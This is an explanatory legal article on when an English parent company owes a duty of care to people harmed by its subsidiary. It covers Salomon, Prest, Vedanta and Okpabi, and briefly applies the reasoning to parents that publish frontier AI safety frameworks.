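# Parent company duty of care from group-wide safety policies: Vedanta, Okpabi and AI safety frameworks

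## Why a parent company is not normally liable for its subsidiary

A parent company owns all or most of the shares in another company, its subsidiary. A large business usually consists of many such companies. One may own a mine in Zambia and another may run pipelines in Nigeria, while a parent at the top sets policy for the whole group. English law treats each company as a separate person. When a subsidiary injures someone, the injured person ordinarily has a claim only against the subsidiary.

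The UK Supreme Court held in *Vedanta Resources PLC and another v Lungowe and others* (2019) and *Okpabi and others v Royal Dutch Shell Plc and another* (2021) that a parent company can arguably owe a duty of care to people its subsidiary harms, and that group-wide policies can help create that duty. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to cause a given kind of harm to a given class of people. A group-wide policy is a standard, manual or framework that a parent issues for all or many companies in its group. Both rulings came before trial, so neither established that a parent had done anything wrong. Their reasoning may also apply to companies that develop advanced AI, because a parent that publishes a safety framework for its AI business may be writing policy for a subsidiary.

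### Separate legal personality

The starting point is *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd*, which the House of Lords decided in November 1896. Aron Salomon had been in the boot trade for over thirty years when, in 1892, he sold his business to a company he had formed for the purpose. The Companies Act 1862 required seven shareholders, so his wife, a daughter and four sons took one share each, and Salomon held the other 20,001. He also took £10,000 of debentures, which are loans secured on a company's assets and repaid before ordinary creditors. Strikes and a slump in the boot trade followed, and within little more than a year the company had defaulted on its interest. Its assets could not cover even the debentures in full, so the unsecured creditors, whom it owed £7,733, stood to get nothing.

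The liquidator tried to make Salomon pay the company's debts. The trial judge agreed with him because he considered the company merely Salomon's agent, and the Court of Appeal thought the arrangement was a scheme contrary to the Act. The House of Lords rejected both views. Lord Halsbury pointed out that the trial judge had contradicted himself. If the company existed in law, the business belonged to it and not to Salomon. If it did not exist, it could not be his agent. Halsbury held that a validly registered company was "like any other independent person" and that its founder's motives were irrelevant. Lord Macnaghten added that this held even if the same people went on managing the same business and receiving the same profits.

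Separate personality determines who owes a debt. Limited liability is a different rule, which caps how much shareholders must contribute towards the company's debts. The legal scholar Bradshaw explains in *Corporate Liability for Toxic Torts Abroad* (2020) that when a company goes into liquidation, its shareholders need contribute only what they have not yet paid for their shares. An investor who agreed to pay £1,000 and has paid £600 can lose the other £400 to the company's creditors, but no more.

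Treating a company as legally separate from its owner can also hurt the owner. In the UK Supreme Court's *Prest v Petrodel Resources Limited and others* (2013), Lord Sumption cited an earlier ruling that the sole owner of a company had no insurable interest in its property, although he would lose money if it were destroyed. He also cited a House of Lords ruling that a parent does not have its subsidiary's documents in its "power", for the purposes of litigation, simply because it owns and controls the group.

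Courts apply the rule to corporate groups as strictly as they applied it to Salomon's family company. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), claimants tried to enforce an American judgment in England against Cape, the British parent of an international mining group. They argued, among other things, that Cape had been present in the United States through its wholly owned subsidiary there. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument even though Cape arguably managed the group as a single economic unit. Lord Justice Slade said that a court could not set *Salomon* aside "merely because it considers that justice so requires".

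Part of the defence of the rule in 1896 was that creditors had consented to the risk. One of the Lords observed that nobody has to trust a limited company, and that anyone thinking of doing so can first find out what capital it has. That is a fair answer to a leather merchant who sold to Salomon's company on credit, but not to a farmer downstream of a mine who never chose to deal with the mining company. Bradshaw makes the related complaint that a parent collects the profits of risky activity while the liabilities stay with the subsidiary, which may be unable to pay. English judges have nevertheless made no general exception for injured people who had no dealings with the company. Lord Sumption remarked in *Prest* that the objection to making controllers answer for a company's contractual liabilities would be just as strong if the liability had not arisen from a contract. Someone who wants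 to sue the parent therefore has to show more than ownership.

### What a claimant must prove in negligence

That something is usually negligence, the part of English law under which people can recover compensation for harm caused by someone else's carelessness. Suppose a landlord hires a gas fitter to service the boiler in a rented flat, and carbon monoxide then poisons the tenant. The tenant has no contract with the fitter, but she can still win compensation from him if she proves four things.

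The claimant must show that the fitter owed her a duty of care, which is easy here because anyone who works on a boiler can foresee that bad work may hurt the people who live with it. She must show breach, meaning that he fell below the standard of a reasonably competent fitter, for example by leaving the flue disconnected. If he did the job properly and missed a fault that no competent fitter would have found, she loses. She must also prove causation, meaning that his bad work caused her loss. He is not liable if the gas came from the boiler in the flat below. Her loss must be of a kind that the law compensates, such as her injury and the wages she lost while she was ill. A café that lost her custom during that time generally cannot recover its lost takings from the fitter.

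Much of the argument about parent companies has concerned whether they owe a duty of care, but that is only the first point a claimant must establish. *Parent Company Liability for a Subsidiary's Operations*, a 2021 Institute of Directors briefing for Irish companies, notes that a parent that owes a duty may still show that it took reasonable care.

English law does not generally oblige people to protect strangers from harm that somebody else inflicts, so a duty is hardest to establish against someone who did nothing. A neighbour who knows that the fitter is careless need not warn the tenant, and a shareholder who only collects dividends is in much the same position. One exception is *Dorset Yacht v Home Office* (1970), where the House of Lords accepted that the Home Office could owe a duty to the owners of a yacht damaged by young offenders who had slipped away from the officers in charge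 of them. According to Bradshaw, the Supreme Court placed parent companies within this line of cases. In these cases, whether A owes C a duty in respect of B's harmful activities depends on what A has done to become involved.

### Piercing the veil, vicarious liability and direct duty

Lawyers have three main ways of trying to make a parent company pay, and much of the imprecise talk about parents being "liable for their subsidiaries" comes from confusing the three.

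Piercing the corporate veil is the most drastic exception, because the court disregards the company's separate personality altogether. The UK Supreme Court showed in *Prest* how rarely this is possible. Yasmin Prest had obtained a divorce order for £17.5 million against her husband Michael, an oil trader who obstructed the proceedings. Two companies he controlled held seven properties in their names, and the trial judge found that he used the group as his "money box". Even so, the justices refused to pierce the veil. Mrs Prest won the properties under ordinary trust law, because the court inferred that the companies held them on trust for her husband and that in law they were already his.

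Lord Sumption used the case to clarify decades of confused authority. In some older decisions, a company had merely concealed who was really acting. He said that a court identifying the real actor is finding facts and leaves the company's separate personality intact. He distinguished this from evasion, as in *Jones v Lipman* (1962), where Mr Lipman agreed to sell a property, changed his mind, and transferred it to an off-the-shelf company he had bought so that the buyers could not enforce the sale. The judge ordered both Lipman and the company to transfer the property to the buyers. From such cases Lord Sumption drew the narrow principle that a court may pierce the veil where a person is already under a legal obligation and deliberately evades it, or frustrates its enforcement, by interposing a company under his control. The court may do so only to remove the advantage he gained, and only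 if no conventional remedy is adequate.

Most claims against parents fail because the obligation must already exist when the company is used to evade it. Lipman owed the buyers their property before his company became involved. But a parent that sets up a subsidiary to run a mine does not yet owe anything to the people who later complain of pollution. If the mine poisons their water, the liability first arises in the subsidiary. Lord Sumption saw no abuse in that. He wrote that relying on the fact that a liability belongs to the company and not to its controller is "what incorporation is all about".

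Timing mattered again in the UK Supreme Court's *Hurstwood Properties (A) Ltd and others v Rossendale Borough Council and another* (2021). Owners of empty commercial buildings had leased them to shell companies with no assets or business, purely to avoid local property taxes. The court let the councils pursue the owners based on the wording of the tax statute, but rejected their attempt to pierce the veil. The tax accrues day by day, so the owners had not used the leases to escape any sum they already owed. The court also said it was debatable whether the evasion principle is coherent.

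Some of their predecessors had gone further in *Prest*. Lord Neuberger could not find any English case in which a court had used the doctrine of veil piercing both properly and successfully, and he was at first inclined to abolish it. Lord Walker thought it was a label for unrelated exceptions rather than a doctrine. Lord Mance and Lord Clarke would not rule out new categories but warned that they would be very rare. Veil piercing is close to useless for people injured by a subsidiary's ordinary operations.

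Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong without disregarding a company's separate legal personality. It usually arises from employment. If a delivery driver negligently runs someone over while working, his employer must pay, even if it was not at fault in choosing, training or supervising him. English courts ask whether the relationship between the two is employment or closely resembles it, and whether the wrong was closely connected with the work. A parent's relationship with a subsidiary that has its own directors, staff and customers does not normally meet the first requirement, because ownership alone does not resemble employment.

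A direct duty is one that the parent owes because of its own conduct. The claimant accepts that parent and subsidiary are different persons and argues that the parent was careless too. In the boiler example, the fitter might work for a small company whose parent wrote the servicing manual and left out the step about the flue. The tenant's complaint against the parent is about the manual, and she could make the same complaint against an outside consultant who had written it. The Institute of Directors quotes a judicial statement that the same legal principles apply to a parent as to a consultant who advises the subsidiary, although a parent has more scope to intervene and so may more easily do enough to incur a duty. This does not conflict with *Salomon*. Lord Sumption noted in *Prest* that a controller may be personally liable, alongside the company, for what he has himself done as its agent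 or as a joint actor, and that a court does not pierce the corporate veil by holding him liable on that basis.

*Vedanta* and *Okpabi* concern only the parent companies' direct duty. The Zambian villagers and Nigerian communities did not ask the court to ignore the subsidiaries' separate existence or to make the parents automatically liable for the subsidiaries' faults. In *Okpabi*, the claimants argued that Royal Dutch Shell itself owed them a duty because it exercised significant control over material aspects of its subsidiary's operations or had assumed responsibility for them. The UK Supreme Court decided that this claim had a real prospect of success at trial, and treated it as ordinary negligence, with no special test for parent companies.

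### Safety frameworks for frontier AI

The policies in those cases dealt with mines and pipelines. A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of the most capable AI systems publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon or carrying out serious cyberattacks. The developer describes a level of ability that would worry it, tests whether new models come near that level, and sets out the precautions or decisions that will follow if they do. Some precautions govern use, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Others protect the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. A framework will often also identify who inside the company decides whether the precautions are good enough for a release. Some passages are firm commitments and others only statements of intention,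 which could matter a good deal to a court.

If one company writes the safety framework and also trains and sells the model, it is responsible for its own conduct and parent liability is not an issue. The difficulty arises when a parent publishes the framework and a subsidiary trains, tests or sells the model, because the parent has then written rules for a dangerous activity that, in law, the subsidiary carries on. *Salomon* protects the parent as a shareholder, but a shareholder does not have to write safety rules, so a claimant might try to hold the parent liable for writing them as its own act. The legal question is when writing safety rules for a subsidiary makes the parent liable to outsiders.

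## What the Supreme Court decided in Vedanta and Okpabi

The UK Supreme Court first took up that question in *Vedanta*, which concerned the Nchanga Copper Mine in the Chingola District of Zambia. The claimants were 1,826 people from four very poor farming communities. The local watercourses were their only source of water for drinking, livestock and irrigation. They said that the mine had repeatedly discharged toxic waste into those watercourses since 2005, damaging their health and farms.

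Konkola Copper Mines (KCM), a Zambian company with about 16,000 employees, owned the mine. Its ultimate parent was Vedanta Resources, a British company whose group employed about 82,000 people, although Vedanta said it had only 19 employees of its own, eight of them directors. The villagers sued both companies in England in July 2015. They sued KCM as the operator of the mine, and Vedanta because, they alleged, it exercised a very high level of control and direction over KCM's mining and its compliance with health, safety and environmental standards.

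Later that year, two communities in Rivers State, in the Niger Delta, began similar claims, which reached the UK Supreme Court as *Okpabi*. King Emere Godwin Bebe Okpabi and his Council of Chiefs sued on behalf of the Ogale community, about 40,000 people who live by farming and fishing. So did 2,335 residents of Bille, a remote community among the creeks, on their own behalf. Both groups alleged that many spills from oil pipelines had contaminated their land and water, that nobody had cleaned up properly, and that they could no longer safely use the water for drinking, washing or fishing.

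The Shell Petroleum Development Company of Nigeria (SPDC) operated the pipelines for a joint venture in which it held 30 per cent and the Nigerian state oil company held 55 per cent. SPDC's parent was Royal Dutch Shell (RDS), which headed the Shell group. The claimants based their case against RDS partly on the mandatory safety and environmental standards it had imposed on SPDC, which they said had failed to protect people living near the pipelines.

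### Why the parents mattered to jurisdiction

Both cases reached the Supreme Court on the preliminary question of whether the English courts could hear them. The claimants could sue the parent companies in England as of right, because an EU regulation that then bound the English courts let a claimant sue a company in the member state where it was domiciled. The European Court of Justice had held in *Owusu v Jackson* (2005) that an English court could not decline such a claim on the ground that a court outside the EU would be more convenient.

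The subsidiaries were foreign companies, so the claimants needed the court's permission to bring them into the English proceedings. They relied on the "necessary or proper party" gateway, which allows someone with a genuine claim against one defendant to add a foreign defendant who belongs in the same dispute. Lawyers call the English company the anchor defendant because the court's power over the foreign one depends on the claim against the English company. If the claim against Vedanta or RDS was hopeless, the claimants could not use the gateway to sue the subsidiary either. The courts therefore spent years on the parents' duty of care at this early stage.

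Vedanta and KCM objected that the villagers were abusing EU law by suing Vedanta so that they could also sue KCM in England. The High Court judge, Mr Justice Coulson, found that this was a substantial reason for suing Vedanta but not the only one. The villagers also wanted a judgment against Vedanta because there was some evidence that KCM might be unable to pay. The Supreme Court concluded from those findings that there was no abuse.

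The claimants also had to show that England was the proper place for the case, or that they ran a real risk of not obtaining justice abroad. Lord Briggs, who gave the judgment in *Vedanta*, found the question of the proper place the hardest issue in the appeal. The mine, the pollution and most of the witnesses were in Zambia, and Zambian law applied. Vedanta had also offered to submit to the Zambian courts, so the villagers could have sued both companies there. He concluded that Zambia would have been the proper place if the villagers could have obtained justice there.

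The villagers kept their case in England because Coulson had found that they probably could not get justice in Zambia. They could not pay for the litigation or get legal aid for it, and Zambian law did not allow lawyers to work under conditional fee agreements, the "no win, no fee" arrangements common in England. Zambian lawyers who might have taken the case anyway lacked the staff and experience for litigation of that size. Coulson did not doubt the independence or competence of Zambian judges. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary of *Vedanta*, the claimants won on three of the four issues and lost only on the proper place for the case. Because of Coulson's finding, that loss did not change the outcome.

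### What counts as a real issue to be tried

The claimants had to show a "real issue to be tried" between them and the parent, meaning that the claim had a real prospect of success. English courts apply the same test when a defendant asks for summary judgment, a ruling that ends a case without a trial. The threshold is low because the court applies it so early. The parties have usually not yet gone through disclosure, in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents, and nobody has cross-examined the witnesses.

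Lord Hamblen, who gave the judgment in *Okpabi*, explained at paragraph 22 that the judge should start with the particulars of claim, the document setting out the claimants' allegations, and ask whether the claimants would have a real prospect of winning if those allegations were true. The judge may reject an alleged fact only if it is demonstrably untrue or unsupportable.

Suppose villagers allege that a parent company's engineers set the maintenance schedule for a pipeline, and the parent offers a manager's statement that the subsidiary set it. That dispute should go to trial, where the villagers' lawyers can question the manager and compare his account with company emails. But if every document showed that the parent bought the pipeline company only after the spill, a judge could safely reject the allegation as false and end the claim against the parent before trial.

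Lord Briggs said at paragraph 45 of *Vedanta* that claimants cannot simply hope, like Dickens's Mr Micawber, that something will turn up on disclosure to fill a gaping hole in their case. But he added that a court cannot ignore reasonable grounds for believing that a fuller investigation may add to the evidence or alter it. This second point especially helps people suing a parent company, because they can see the pollution and read the annual report, but the companies hold the minutes and correspondence that show who actually ran the mine. Lord Briggs thought it "blindingly obvious" that the case against Vedanta would depend heavily on such documents.

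### How the Court of Appeal divided over Shell

By the end of 2017, the High Court and the Court of Appeal had both found the claim against Vedanta arguable. But in January 2017 Mr Justice Fraser held that the Nigerian claimants had no arguable case that RDS owed them a duty of care, and in February 2018 the Court of Appeal agreed by two judges to one.

Lord Justice Simon, in the majority, distinguished a parent that controls its subsidiary's operations, or shares control of them, from a parent that issues mandatory policies so that the whole group works to the same standards. He thought issuing such policies plainly could not amount to taking control. In his view, the claimants' evidence "proved too much" because it showed Shell standardising its practices in every country where it worked. If that were enough for a duty of care, Royal Dutch Shell might be liable to an indeterminate number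 of people for indeterminate sums.

Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Chancellor of the High Court, reached the same result for slightly different reasons. RDS had not written its policies specifically for SPDC, and it expected SPDC to apply them and supervise their application. He said the claimants would have needed evidence that RDS had taken on enforcement itself. He also thought it would be surprising if a parent went to the trouble of creating a network of subsidiaries, each with its own management, while intending to assume responsibility for all their operations. That is a fair account of why companies set up subsidiaries, but the claimants' case was about what RDS had done, not what a typical parent would want.

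Lord Justice Sales dissented. He thought the mandatory standards were significant because they could give RDS's senior executives a means of controlling SPDC in practice. The executives could review how SPDC applied the standards in Nigeria and, if dissatisfied, use them as a basis for imposing their own measures. He also considered it well arguable that RDS had expertise that SPDC lacked, gathered from across the group, and that RDS had given SPDC directions about the risk of oil spills and then sought to enforce them.

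Sales also answered the worry about indeterminate liability. Everyone would accept that a parent with one subsidiary could owe a duty if it had become sufficiently involved in that subsidiary's work. He asked why a parent that had done the same with many subsidiaries should escape the duty because its group was large.

### The ruling in Vedanta on parent companies and group policies

The defendants in *Vedanta* relied on the majority's decision when their own case reached the Supreme Court in January 2019. They mainly argued that a duty owed by Vedanta would be a novel and controversial extension of negligence, so the lower courts should have examined the villagers' evidence much more closely before letting the claim proceed. Lord Briggs, with whom the other four justices agreed, pointed out that a truly novel claim would be less suitable for early dismissal, because courts prefer to decide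 difficult new points of law after a trial has established the facts.

He then rejected the idea that the claim was novel. He said at paragraph 49 that the liability of parent companies for their subsidiaries' activities is not a distinct category of negligence. Owning a subsidiary gives the parent an opportunity to take charge of its operations, but no duty to do so. Whether the parent owes a duty of care depends on how far, and in what way, it used that opportunity to "take over, intervene in, control, supervise or advise" the management of the activity that caused the harm.

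At paragraph 50 Lord Briggs adopted the comparison between a parent and an outside consultant that Sales had made in *AAA v Unilever plc* (2018). Sales had also suggested that claims would usually succeed where the parent had taken over or shared the management of the activity, or where it had advised the subsidiary on how to manage a particular risk. Lord Briggs found this helpful but did not want courts to force every case into one of these two types, because groups are organised in so many ways. They range from groups whose parent is a passive investor to those run as a single business, as Lehman Brothers was until its insolvency made the boundaries between its companies matter again. At paragraph 54 he traced the governing principles back to *Dorset Yacht*.

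Lord Briggs was not persuaded that any "reliable limiting principle" prevented a parent from incurring a duty merely by laying down policies for the whole group and expecting each subsidiary's managers to comply (paragraph 52). Charles Gibson QC, KCM's barrister, had argued for this principle, drawing it from the Court of Appeal's decisions in *Unilever* and *Okpabi*. Lord Briggs reasoned that group guidelines on a dangerous activity such as mining might contain systemic errors, and that a subsidiary that followed them as a matter of course might then injure people outside the company. In *Chandler v Cape* (2012), a parent was liable for an unsafe system of asbestos manufacture at its subsidiary's factory. Lord Briggs found it difficult to see why the parent would have been any less responsible if it had written the same system into a policy for factories around the world.

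Lord Briggs rejected the claim that policies can never create a duty. Under his approach, whether a policy creates one depends on what it contained and what the parent and subsidiary did with it. A parent can still win by showing that its policy was sound general guidance and that the subsidiary made its own decisions.

In Vedanta, Lord Briggs said at paragraph 61 that he might have been less persuaded than the lower courts by the villagers' evidence of a management services agreement between the companies and the statement of a KCM middle manager. But he considered Vedanta's published statements about its environmental supervision sufficient on their own to make the claim well arguable.

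### Why the Supreme Court reversed the decision on Shell

After *Vedanta*, the Supreme Court gave the Nigerian claimants permission to appeal and invited the parties to consider whether they still needed a full hearing. The parties went ahead with one in June 2020. In February 2021 the court unanimously held, in a judgment by Lord Hamblen, that the Court of Appeal majority had been wrong to find no real issue to be tried.

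He allowed the appeal because the lower courts had conducted a "mini-trial", weighing disputed evidence as a trial judge would but without the disclosure and cross-examination that make a trial reliable. The claimants had filed 26 witness statements and expert reports and the defendants had filed 17. The witness statements ran to more than 2,000 pages. Fraser had made findings on this material, and the Court of Appeal had corrected some of his errors and then weighed the evidence again itself.

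The Chancellor, for example, had described SPDC's evidence that RDS was not closely involved in its daily operations as "not really capable of challenge". But Rebecca Sedgwick, who had worked in SPDC's security department, had challenged it, saying that senior managers outside SPDC took its key decisions on safety and the environment. The Chancellor may have been right to prefer the companies' account, but he could not properly choose between the witnesses on written evidence alone.

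Lord Hamblen also criticised how the majority had treated documents that the claimants did not yet have. Simon had looked only at the material already available. The Chancellor had asked whether there was a clear prospect that new documents would give the claimants a real prospect of success, which was too strict. Under paragraph 128 of *Okpabi*, the court should ask whether there are reasonable grounds for believing that disclosure may materially add to or alter the evidence on whether the claim has a real prospect of success.

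Sedgwick did not give the claimants the document setting out how RDS organised and controlled the group until the case was before the Court of Appeal. RDS produced its group safety framework on the last day of the hearing there, after the judges ordered it to. If the claimants had not appealed from Fraser's decision, no judge would have considered either document. The Court of Appeal majority reasoned that these high-level documents did not show RDS controlling SPDC's operations and that further documents were unlikely to do so. Lord Hamblen replied that operational control is most likely to appear in operational documents, and that the claimants had not yet received any.

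RDS and SPDC had earlier taken a similar view. In 2016 they asked Fraser to hold a separate early trial on the duty of care, arguing that the claims involved "a welter of evidence incapable of summary determination". Fraser refused, and the companies then persuaded him to decide the issue against the claimants without a trial.

The claimants were partly to blame for the mini-trial. Lord Hamblen noted that they had not amended their particulars of claim as their case changed, which left the Court of Appeal without a clear set of allegations to assess. Lord Briggs had complained of similar excess in *Vedanta*, where the parties put 8,945 pages and 142 legal authorities before the Supreme Court, although the appeal raised only one difficult point of law.

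Under the Supreme Court's approach, a parent company with a good defence may have to go through disclosure and a long trial before it can establish that it owed no duty. But the stricter approach would let a parent end a case by relying on its own witnesses while it still held most of the documents that could contradict them.

### Control, presumptions and the Caparo test

The Court of Appeal's error in conducting a mini-trial was enough to decide the appeal, so Lord Hamblen commented only briefly on its other errors and did not decide whether they had affected the result. Those comments carry less formal weight than his reason for allowing the appeal, but most of them apply what the Supreme Court had already said in *Vedanta*.

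At paragraphs 143 to 145 of *Okpabi*, Lord Hamblen confirmed that the Court of Appeal was wrong to the extent that it suggested that issuing group-wide policies can never in itself give rise to a duty of care. At paragraph 150 he rejected the Chancellor's assumption that a parent is unlikely to take on responsibility for its subsidiaries' operations. Groups differ in how separate they keep their companies, so a court should not start with a presumption for or against a duty.

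He also thought that the majority had focused too much on control, which he called "just a starting point" at paragraph 147. In a sense every parent controls its subsidiary, since it can usually replace the directors. That power lets the parent get involved in managing the business, and the court has to ask how far it did so in the activity that caused the harm. A parent that could dismiss the whole board but has never been involved in pipeline maintenance controls the subsidiary without managing its pipelines. It would be managing them if its engineers ran the maintenance programme, even if the subsidiary's directors formally approved each decision.

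His remaining correction, at paragraph 151, concerned the threefold test for a duty of care that lawyers had taken from *Caparo Industries plc v Dickman* (1990), a House of Lords decision. The test requires a claimant to show that the harm was foreseeable, that the relationship between the parties was close enough ("proximity"), and that imposing a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. Both sides in *Vedanta* had invited Coulson to start from *Caparo*, and the lower courts in *Okpabi* had used it too. Lord Hamblen held that this was the wrong approach, because parent company claims fall under established principles and do not require the court to recognise a new category of liability.

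Under the third part of the *Caparo* test, the Court of Appeal majority had considered whether a duty would be fair to RDS, and the Chancellor had reasoned that an international parent was unlikely to undertake a duty to everyone its subsidiaries' operations might affect. Under the approach in *Vedanta*, general doubts like these cannot defeat a claim at the outset, and the court looks instead at what the particular parent did.

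### The four routes

Because of *Vedanta*, the Nigerian claimants had by then rearranged their legal argument under four headings, which they called "*Vedanta* routes". Lord Hamblen set them out at paragraph 26:

1. The parent takes over the management of the relevant activity or shares it with the subsidiary.
2. The parent gives defective advice, or issues defective group-wide policies that the subsidiary implements as a matter of course.
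3. The parent issues group-wide policies and takes active steps to make sure that the subsidiary implements them.
4. The parent holds itself out as exercising a particular degree of supervision and control over the subsidiary, whether or not it does.

Lord Hamblen warned at paragraph 27 that these are convenient headings, not special tests for parent companies. A claimant whose facts fit one heading must still show that the ordinary law of negligence imposes a duty. A claim does not fail just because its facts are spread across several headings.

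He held at paragraph 153 that the claim against RDS raised a real issue to be tried under Routes 1 and 3, relying on the claimants' allegations and the two internal Shell documents that had emerged during the appeal. He preferred not to rule on Routes 2 and 4 because the claimants had not built their particulars of claim around them. He also observed that the claimants had not yet identified any systemic errors in RDS's policies.

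Route 2 therefore has less support than the others. Lord Briggs explained in *Vedanta* how a defective policy could create a duty, but he found the claim in that case arguable because Vedanta had said that it also implemented its standards through training, monitoring and enforcement. The Supreme Court did not have to decide in either case whether a defective policy alone would be enough for a claim to go to trial.

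### What the court left undecided

The Supreme Court did not find that Vedanta or RDS owed anyone a duty of care, or that either had been careless. Lord Briggs said only that the villagers might be able to prove enough intervention by Vedanta at trial, after full disclosure. Commentators have often overstated the decision. King & Wood Mallesons' *The sins of the child*, a law firm's summary, wrongly states that the court found a breach by Vedanta. Building's *A cautionary tale for companies with subsidiaries operating overseas*, an article in a construction trade magazine, says that the High Court judge was entitled to conclude that Vedanta did owe a duty, when he had concluded only that it arguably did.

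The court also did not decide what Zambian or Nigerian law requires. In *Vedanta*, Zambian law governed the villagers' claim, and the parties accepted that the Zambian courts would arguably follow English principles. In *Okpabi*, the parties agreed to treat English and Nigerian law as materially the same. At a trial, either side might have called experts to show that the foreign law differed from English law.

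The claim against Vedanta never reached that stage. According to *Vedanta Zambia* (2021), published by the villagers' solicitors, Leigh Day, the two sides announced on 18 January 2021 that Vedanta and KCM had agreed to settle all the claims "without admission of liability". By then there were more than 2,500 claimants, 643 of them children. The Supreme Court decided *Okpabi* less than a month later, and the claims against Shell continued in the lower courts.

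## Managing the subsidiary's activity and enforcing group policy

The Nigerian claimants had an arguable case under Routes 1 and 3, which both depend on what the parent did in practice. Route 1 covers a parent that takes over or shares the management of the relevant activity, and Route 3 covers one that takes active steps to make sure the subsidiary implements group-wide policies.

The relevant activity is the one that caused the harm, which in *Okpabi* was the operation of the pipelines. Running a subsidiary's payroll, for example, would not count as managing its pipelines. But joint management is enough, so the claimants did not have to show that Royal Dutch Shell (RDS) had displaced the managers of its Nigerian subsidiary, SPDC.

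Route 3 comes from paragraph 53 of *Vedanta*, where Lord Briggs said that policies that do not create a duty by themselves may do so if the parent takes active steps, "by training, supervision and enforcement", to see that its subsidiaries implement them. In *Parent Companies can have a Duty of Care* (Cambridge University Press, 2019), Robert McCorquodale, a law professor who represented two of the interveners in the case, described this as an extension of *Chandler v Cape*.

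Suppose a parent requires every subsidiary to inspect its pipelines once a year. If it only publishes the rule on its website, it has proclaimed a policy and done nothing more. It goes further if it trains the inspectors, sends its own auditors to check their reports, and cuts a manager's bonus when an inspection is late. Although the subsidiary still operates the pipelines and the rule itself may be sensible, a claimant could then complain that the parent's auditors carelessly passed a corroded pipe.

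Lord Briggs did not say how much training or supervision is enough. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary of *Vedanta*, the extent of Vedanta's intervention in the mine was purely a question of fact, but Zambian law determined how much intervention would make it liable. A trial judge who accepted everything the villagers alleged about Vedanta's supervision would therefore still have to decide whether it was enough.

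### Controlling a company and managing its work

The UK Supreme Court recorded Vedanta's defence that it was merely an indirect owner of Konkola Copper Mines. Yet Vedanta had also stated in published materials that the Zambian government's significant minority stake did not reduce Vedanta's ultimate control of the company. Both statements could be true regardless of who was managing the mine.

Lord Hamblen distinguished control from management at paragraph 147 of *Okpabi*. The distinction also covers a subsidiary that keeps legal control of its activities but hands the actual management of some of them to "emissaries of its parent". There might then be nothing unusual in its board papers.

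Control over spending is harder to classify. According to the claimants, the evidence of Rebecca Sedgwick, the former SPDC security employee, showed that RDS could veto SPDC's spending on preventing and cleaning up spills. The Chancellor, in the Court of Appeal majority, thought that needing the parent's approval did not indicate that RDS controlled SPDC's operations. That is reasonable for an annual budget, which any careful shareholder might want to approve, but a parent that refuses to pay for a particular length of replacement pipe has made an operational decision about the pipeline.

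### The Shell documents as evidence of management

The claimants relied heavily on two internal Shell documents. The RDS Control Framework set out how the group organised itself and who could take decisions, and Lord Hamblen called it "effectively the RDS organisational constitution". The HSSE (health, security, safety and environment) Control Framework contained the group's safety and environmental requirements. Much of what follows is the claimants' reading of these documents, and the UK Supreme Court made no finding on whether that reading was right.

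Under the Control Framework, Shell divided its work into four "Businesses", which were not companies. SPDC was part of Upstream, the Business that covered oil exploration and extraction. The head of each Business sat on RDS's Executive Committee and answered to RDS's chief executive. Shell also had "Functions", which gave guidance and services to all the Businesses. Someone working on SPDC's pipelines might therefore answer both to SPDC's directors and, through Upstream, to RDS.

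This structure would have allowed RDS to manage the pipelines without going through SPDC's board. It does not prove that RDS did so, because a reporting line may carry only monthly performance figures. Even Lord Justice Simon, who rejected the claim, accepted that Shell's organisation along business lines "plainly assists" the claimants.

The rules on approvals are stronger evidence for Route 1. Shell staff could hold corporate authority, as employees of a particular company, and organisational authority, as members of a Business or Function. SPDC itself had to take any formal, binding decision about its affairs, but the Business or Function gave its advice and consent beforehand. Under the framework, "Organisational approval, as a general rule, precedes corporate approval." Suppose an Upstream manager had to agree before SPDC's directors could vote to replace a length of pipe, and the directors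 always followed that manager's view. Upstream would then have shared in the decision, even if the minutes recorded it as the directors' alone.

The same passage also helps the defence. Shell wrote that each company, for legal and tax purposes, "stays in control over its own assets and personnel". It described authority as coming from RDS's board "and other Shell company boards", so an Upstream manager who approved a repair might have been using power delegated by SPDC's own directors. RDS and SPDC also suggested that RDS could delegate only its own work on corporate governance and group strategy. Lord Hamblen replied that the framework gave RDS's chief executive and Executive Committee much wider responsibilities, including for the safe condition of Shell's facilities.

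The HSSE Control Framework listed more than 170 design engineering practices with mandatory process safety requirements. Lord Justice Sales noted that Shell's engineering practices covered the principal aspects of managing the pipelines. A detailed specification leaves a subsidiary much less to decide than a general instruction to protect the environment. The Chancellor nevertheless considered the standards high-level "even when quite specific at an engineering level". He also saw no real evidence that RDS had imposed them, although RDS described them as mandatory. His first point is hard to follow, but on the second there was a real gap in the evidence, which the claimants had to fill under Route 3, because a long list of requirements does not show that anybody checked whether SPDC was meeting them.

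Every year the head of each Business and Function sent an assurance letter to RDS's chief executive, Executive Committee and board, confirming how far their operations complied with the Control Framework. Shell also had an internal audit unit. These arrangements suggest supervision, although receiving such letters is not supervision if the parent does not read them.

Much would therefore depend on what RDS did when a letter or an audit reported a failure. The claimants said that RDS made senior managers responsible for getting the problem fixed. They also alleged that RDS's executive pay scheme depended to a significant degree on SPDC's sustainable development performance, which would have given its executives a reason to follow up. In related proceedings, a Dutch appeal court had ordered RDS and SPDC to produce assurance letters, pipeline audits and the action plans that followed them. Such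 documents could show whether RDS had enforced its standards.

The rule on reporting serious spills is weaker evidence of management than it may appear. Staff had to notify a member of RDS's Executive Committee and a senior safety executive within 24 hours if more than 1,000 litres of oil, about six barrels, escaped in a sensitive area. This shows that RDS wanted to know about such spills, but the Court of Appeal majority thought that wanting to stay informed about significant issues was different from controlling daily operations (CMS Law-Now, 2018). The Supreme Court reversed the majority's decision, but the distinction is still fair.

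The claimants had better evidence about what happened after such a report. Paddy Briggs, who worked for the Shell group until 2002, said that head office required immediate reports of even small or medium spills so that the response could draw on Shell's worldwide experience. He left before the group's restructuring in 2005, so his account could not establish what RDS did later. But under the HSSE Control Framework, a central expert group had to approve alternative emergency plans for businesses that could not meet certain requirements. Approving a response plan means helping to decide how the company will deal with a spill, which goes further than being notified of one.

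Sedgwick's evidence went well beyond the documents. She called the position of SPDC's managing director "effectively a puppet role" and said that a member of RDS's Executive Committee made all the key decisions on safety and the environment. A trial judge who believed her could easily find joint management.

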